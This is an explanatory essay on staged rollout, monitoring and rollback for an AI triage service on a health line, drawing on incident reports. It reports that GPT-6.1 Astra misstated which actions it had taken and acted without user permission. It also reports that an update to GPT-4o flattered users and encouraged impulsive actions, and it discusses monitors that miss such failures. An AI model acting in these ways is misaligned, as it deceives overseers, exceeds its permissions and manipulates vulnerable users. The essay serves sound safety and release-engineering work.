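| Who may stop the release | Any duty nurse or engineer, without asking; only the clinical and technical leads together may restart it |
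| What runs instead | The old version, or failing that a fixed reply telling patients that nobody has assessed their message and to phone if it is urgent |

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) suggests setting an acceptable failure rate for each type of use, with separate classes for critical decisions and experiments. This is sensible, but the health line also needs a separate rate for each language.

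In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it compared poorly with the previous model on safety. According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model was less prone to laziness than its predecessor, but it was not always honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the earlier model on two evaluations covering these faults. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI did not let the improvement in one area make up for the decline in others, which is how a limit should work. However, a model that meets a bar set by its predecessor may be no safer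 than that predecessor.

### How many messages the canary needs

Suppose the old version gives false reassurance in 1 of 10,000 live replies, and the team expects the same rate from the new one. With 1% of traffic, the new version answers 10,000 messages a day. By the 3/*n* rule, the team needs 30,000 messages, or three days, for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

One failure tells the team very little, though, because the old version would have produced about three in the same period. The useful question is whether the new version is worse. For rare failures, the number of messages needed in each group is approximately

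n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old version's failure rate and p₂ is the higher rate the team wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise to p₂ (80% power). For a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, this gives 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or about 235,000 messages in each group. At 1% of traffic, collecting that many takes 24 days.

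| Share on the new version | Likely to see one failure within | Likely to detect a doubling within | Extra failures a day if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 24 days | 1 |
| 10% | 7 hours | 2.4 days | 10 |
| 50% | 1.4 hours | 11 hours | 50 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives about 24 extra failures in every row. A small canary therefore doesn't reduce the harm from a doubling, because the team needs the same number of messages to detect it however fast they arrive. With a severe fault, the delay comes from the time staff take to respond, so a small canary does reduce the harm. If a fault spoils 1 reply in 100 and staff take three hours to notice and reverse it, it harms about 12 patients at 1% of traffic and 1,250 at full traffic.

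A reasonable plan is to run at 1% for three days to catch disasters, then at 10% for a full week, which includes a weekend and provides 700,000 messages. That is enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate in a single language group, which would take 47 days at 1% but less than five at 10%. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, all these detection times grow by a quarter.

The team also has to avoid testing for a difference every morning at the 5% significance level, because 24 daily tests would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to roughly one in four. It can instead test once, at the end, or use a stricter level for each daily test.

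The limit of six cases in a day is meant to catch a much worse version quickly. If the new version is as good as the old one, it has about a 1.4% chance of reaching the limit in 24 days. If it is ten times worse, it has a 93% chance of reaching it on the first day. A version that is only twice as bad would reach it within 24 days about a third of the time, so the slower comparison is still necessary.

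The canary group must be chosen at random, or the comparison will be misleading. For one of its systems, Cloudflare releases changes to free customers first. This protects paying customers, but a change that works for free customers could still fail for others. On the health line, the software should also assign each patient, rather than each message, to a version, so that nobody switches versions mid-conversation.

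### Why slow feedback loops need a longer comparison

Some effects take months to appear, even if the team gives the new version to more patients and collects more messages. The team can't know whether patients write again within 60 days until 60 days have passed. It also can't see how the new version affects its successor's training data until after at least one monthly retraining, and the damage may be clear only after two or three retrainings.

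The team should therefore keep perhaps 5% of patients on the old version for at least three retrainings, and separate the two groups' logs so that neither version trains on the other's data.

Comparing each version only with the last one also misses slow changes. Suppose the team accepts any version whose failure rate is no more than 25% above its predecessor's. If the rate rises 20% with each monthly version, every version passes, but the rate roughly triples in six months. ChatGPT's goblins built up similarly over several releases. OpenAI contrasts them with ordinary bugs, which lower a test score and can be traced to a specific change. Also comparing each new version with one fixed old version would catch such slow changes.

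A long comparison raises an ethical problem if the new version turns out to be much safer, because the comparison group gets worse care. At that point the team should move those patients to the new version and rely on a fixed set of test messages, which will show changes in the model but not in the patients.

### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI followed many of these steps in April 2025 and still released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that it had to withdraw. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

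The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. The automated test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company went ahead on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' unexplained doubts.

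OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get good ratings. A model trained to please users will score well when users rate it. The release decision should therefore depend on a measure that the training did not reward, such as a nurse's verdict on the health line.

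The test was also a poor guide to long-term effects, since flattery may be pleasant in one conversation but harmful over a month. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems such as deception block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to give testers' impressions more weight. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over concerns about its honesty, is consistent with that promise.

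### Faults that Claude's tests missed

A model can also get worse when nobody has changed it. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude was giving poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model.

The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it far more common, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's request went to a wrong server, their later requests tended to go there too.

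The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third arose when engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug that could drop the most probable next word.

Anthropic tries changes on small canary groups first. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect by grading answers. Suppose Claude normally gives good answers to 90% of test questions, and misrouting spoils every answer it affects. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by only 0.7 points, and detecting the drop would take about 28,000 graded answers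 in each group. If misrouting spoiled only one in four of the answers it affected, it would take about 440,000. The team would do better to count misrouted requests directly, which doesn't require judging quality.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. The following spring, users complained again, this time about Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) again found three causes:

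| Change | Purpose | What went wrong | Days until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the default reasoning effort | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent | 34 |
| Clear old reasoning after an idle hour | Cheaper, faster restarts | A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things | 15 |
| Limit the length of replies | Less verbose answers | The quality of its code fell | 4 |

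The first change was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic misjudged, so better bug detection would not have stopped it. The second contained a bug but passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated display change hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The third passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop showed up only in a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation.

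The delay also damaged users' trust in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and users who felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Anthropic has since promised that any change that might make the model less capable will be released gradually, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before the rollout continues.

The new faults arose in the product around the model and did not affect the interface that other companies use, so they do not show that the 2025 promises failed. They do show how much a release process misses if it covers only new models. Changes to prompts, default settings and traffic routing need canary releases too.

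### Drift alarms and broken monitors

After the release, the team watches for drift, a gradual change in the messages or in the model's behaviour. A rise in the share of flagged messages could come from either. To tell them apart, the team can run the same 1,000 test messages through the system every day. If the answers change by more than chance would explain, the cause must be in the system, and if the model is rented, it may be an unannounced update.

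Staff learn to ignore alarms if too many are false. If the team tracks 50 measures and each raises a false alarm on 1 day in 100, staff will get a false alarm every two days on average. Cutting the rate to 1 day in 1,000 for each measure reduces this to one every 20 days, but the team will miss more of the smaller changes.

Alarms also fail to go off. Bajaj examined 36 public incidents and found that 53% were silent, meaning people learned of them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This figure can't be taken as a rate for AI systems in general, because one person chose the incidents and Bajaj counts every failure of the evaluation system as silent, which makes part of the result true by definition. Bajaj also cites a more useful case from other research, in which a system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of measurement while the variety of its output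 fell 6.5-fold.

Bajaj separates failures that an extra monitor would catch from those that no available signal can reveal. Missed emergencies on the health line belong to the second group until nurses check a random sample of unflagged messages.

Monitoring can even cause the failure. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI took down ChatGPT and everything else it ran by installing a new service to collect data about the health of its computer clusters. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that every machine began sending resource-intensive requests to the software that manages its cluster. Each request required more resources on larger clusters, so the problem did not appear in a test on a small one.

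Machines also kept copies of network addresses for up to 20 minutes, so services kept working after the management software had failed. OpenAI's rollout to every cluster took 29 minutes and was nearly over before users noticed a problem. Engineers found the cause within minutes, but they needed the overloaded management software to remove the new service, and full recovery took more than four hours.

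Each step of the health line's release must last longer than the slowest warning sign takes to appear. If complaints take two days to arrive, a one-day step is too short. The team should also test its alarms each day by inserting an invented patient and a known bad reply, because the absence of alerts could mean either that the service is healthy or that an alarm is broken.

### Automatic stops and the way back

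Software can reverse a bad release faster than people can. After its 2025 outages, Cloudflare built a tool called Snapstone that releases changes to settings gradually, monitors the network's health and undoes any change that harms it. If a new file is unreadable, the network keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare says a repeat of its November 2025 fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible because crashes are easy to count. An automatic stop is much less reliable when an AI system gives false reassurance, because someone has to recognise that the reassurance is false first.

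Automatic stops carry risks. A faulty monitor could reverse a good release, perhaps one that fixed a security flaw. If half of all patients return to the old version within a minute, and the team has already given up some of that version's servers, the old version may fail too. A safe rule for the health line is that software may stop the release from expanding and return patients to a version that is still running with enough capacity. It may do this only once, so that the service doesn't switch back and forth. Only people may turn the model off altogether. Turning it off would send every message to the nurses, who would need the overload limits already described.

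The team should measure how long a rollback takes at a busy hour and check that the rollback does not depend on whatever has just failed. Cloudflare uses its own security products to protect its internal tools, so an outage could have locked its engineers out of those tools. The company created backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026.

Returning to the old model also leaves the new one's replies and patients' ratings of them in the logs. The team has to remove both before the next retraining.

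### What a reviewer should ask for

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It states each claim, the evidence for it, the argument that connects them and what would prove the claim wrong. A reviewer of the health line could ask for this:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new version is no more dangerous than the old one for either language group | Confirmed failures and message counts for each group; the grader's catch rate; limits dated before the release | Patients were assigned at random, so only the version differs | Too few messages to detect a doubling in one group, or a measure that training rewarded |
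| Staff will notice a severe fault within a day | Records of planted faults and how long each alarm took | The alarms have caught known faults under live conditions | A planted fault that raised no alarm, or a likely type of fault that nobody has planted |
| The service can return safely to the old version | A timed rollback at a busy hour | The team has done it under realistic load | A rollback that needs the failed component, or an old version without enough capacity |
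| The new version is not distorting later training data | Random checks over three retrainings, with separate logs | The checks find emergencies that the model missed | A growing number of missed emergencies, or one group writing less often |
| The people in charge dealt with known doubts | Every tester's objection, the reply and the name of whoever decided | Someone with authority answered each objection with evidence | An objection dismissed because the average looked good |

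The reviewer should ask for original records rather than announcements. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that public reports of organisations' responses to AI incidents do not prove that anyone carried out the responses or that they worked.

GPT-4o's release would have failed on the first and last rows of this table. OpenAI had plenty of evidence that users liked the update, but no sound argument that this meant it was safe. It also had no evidence that answered its testers' doubts.
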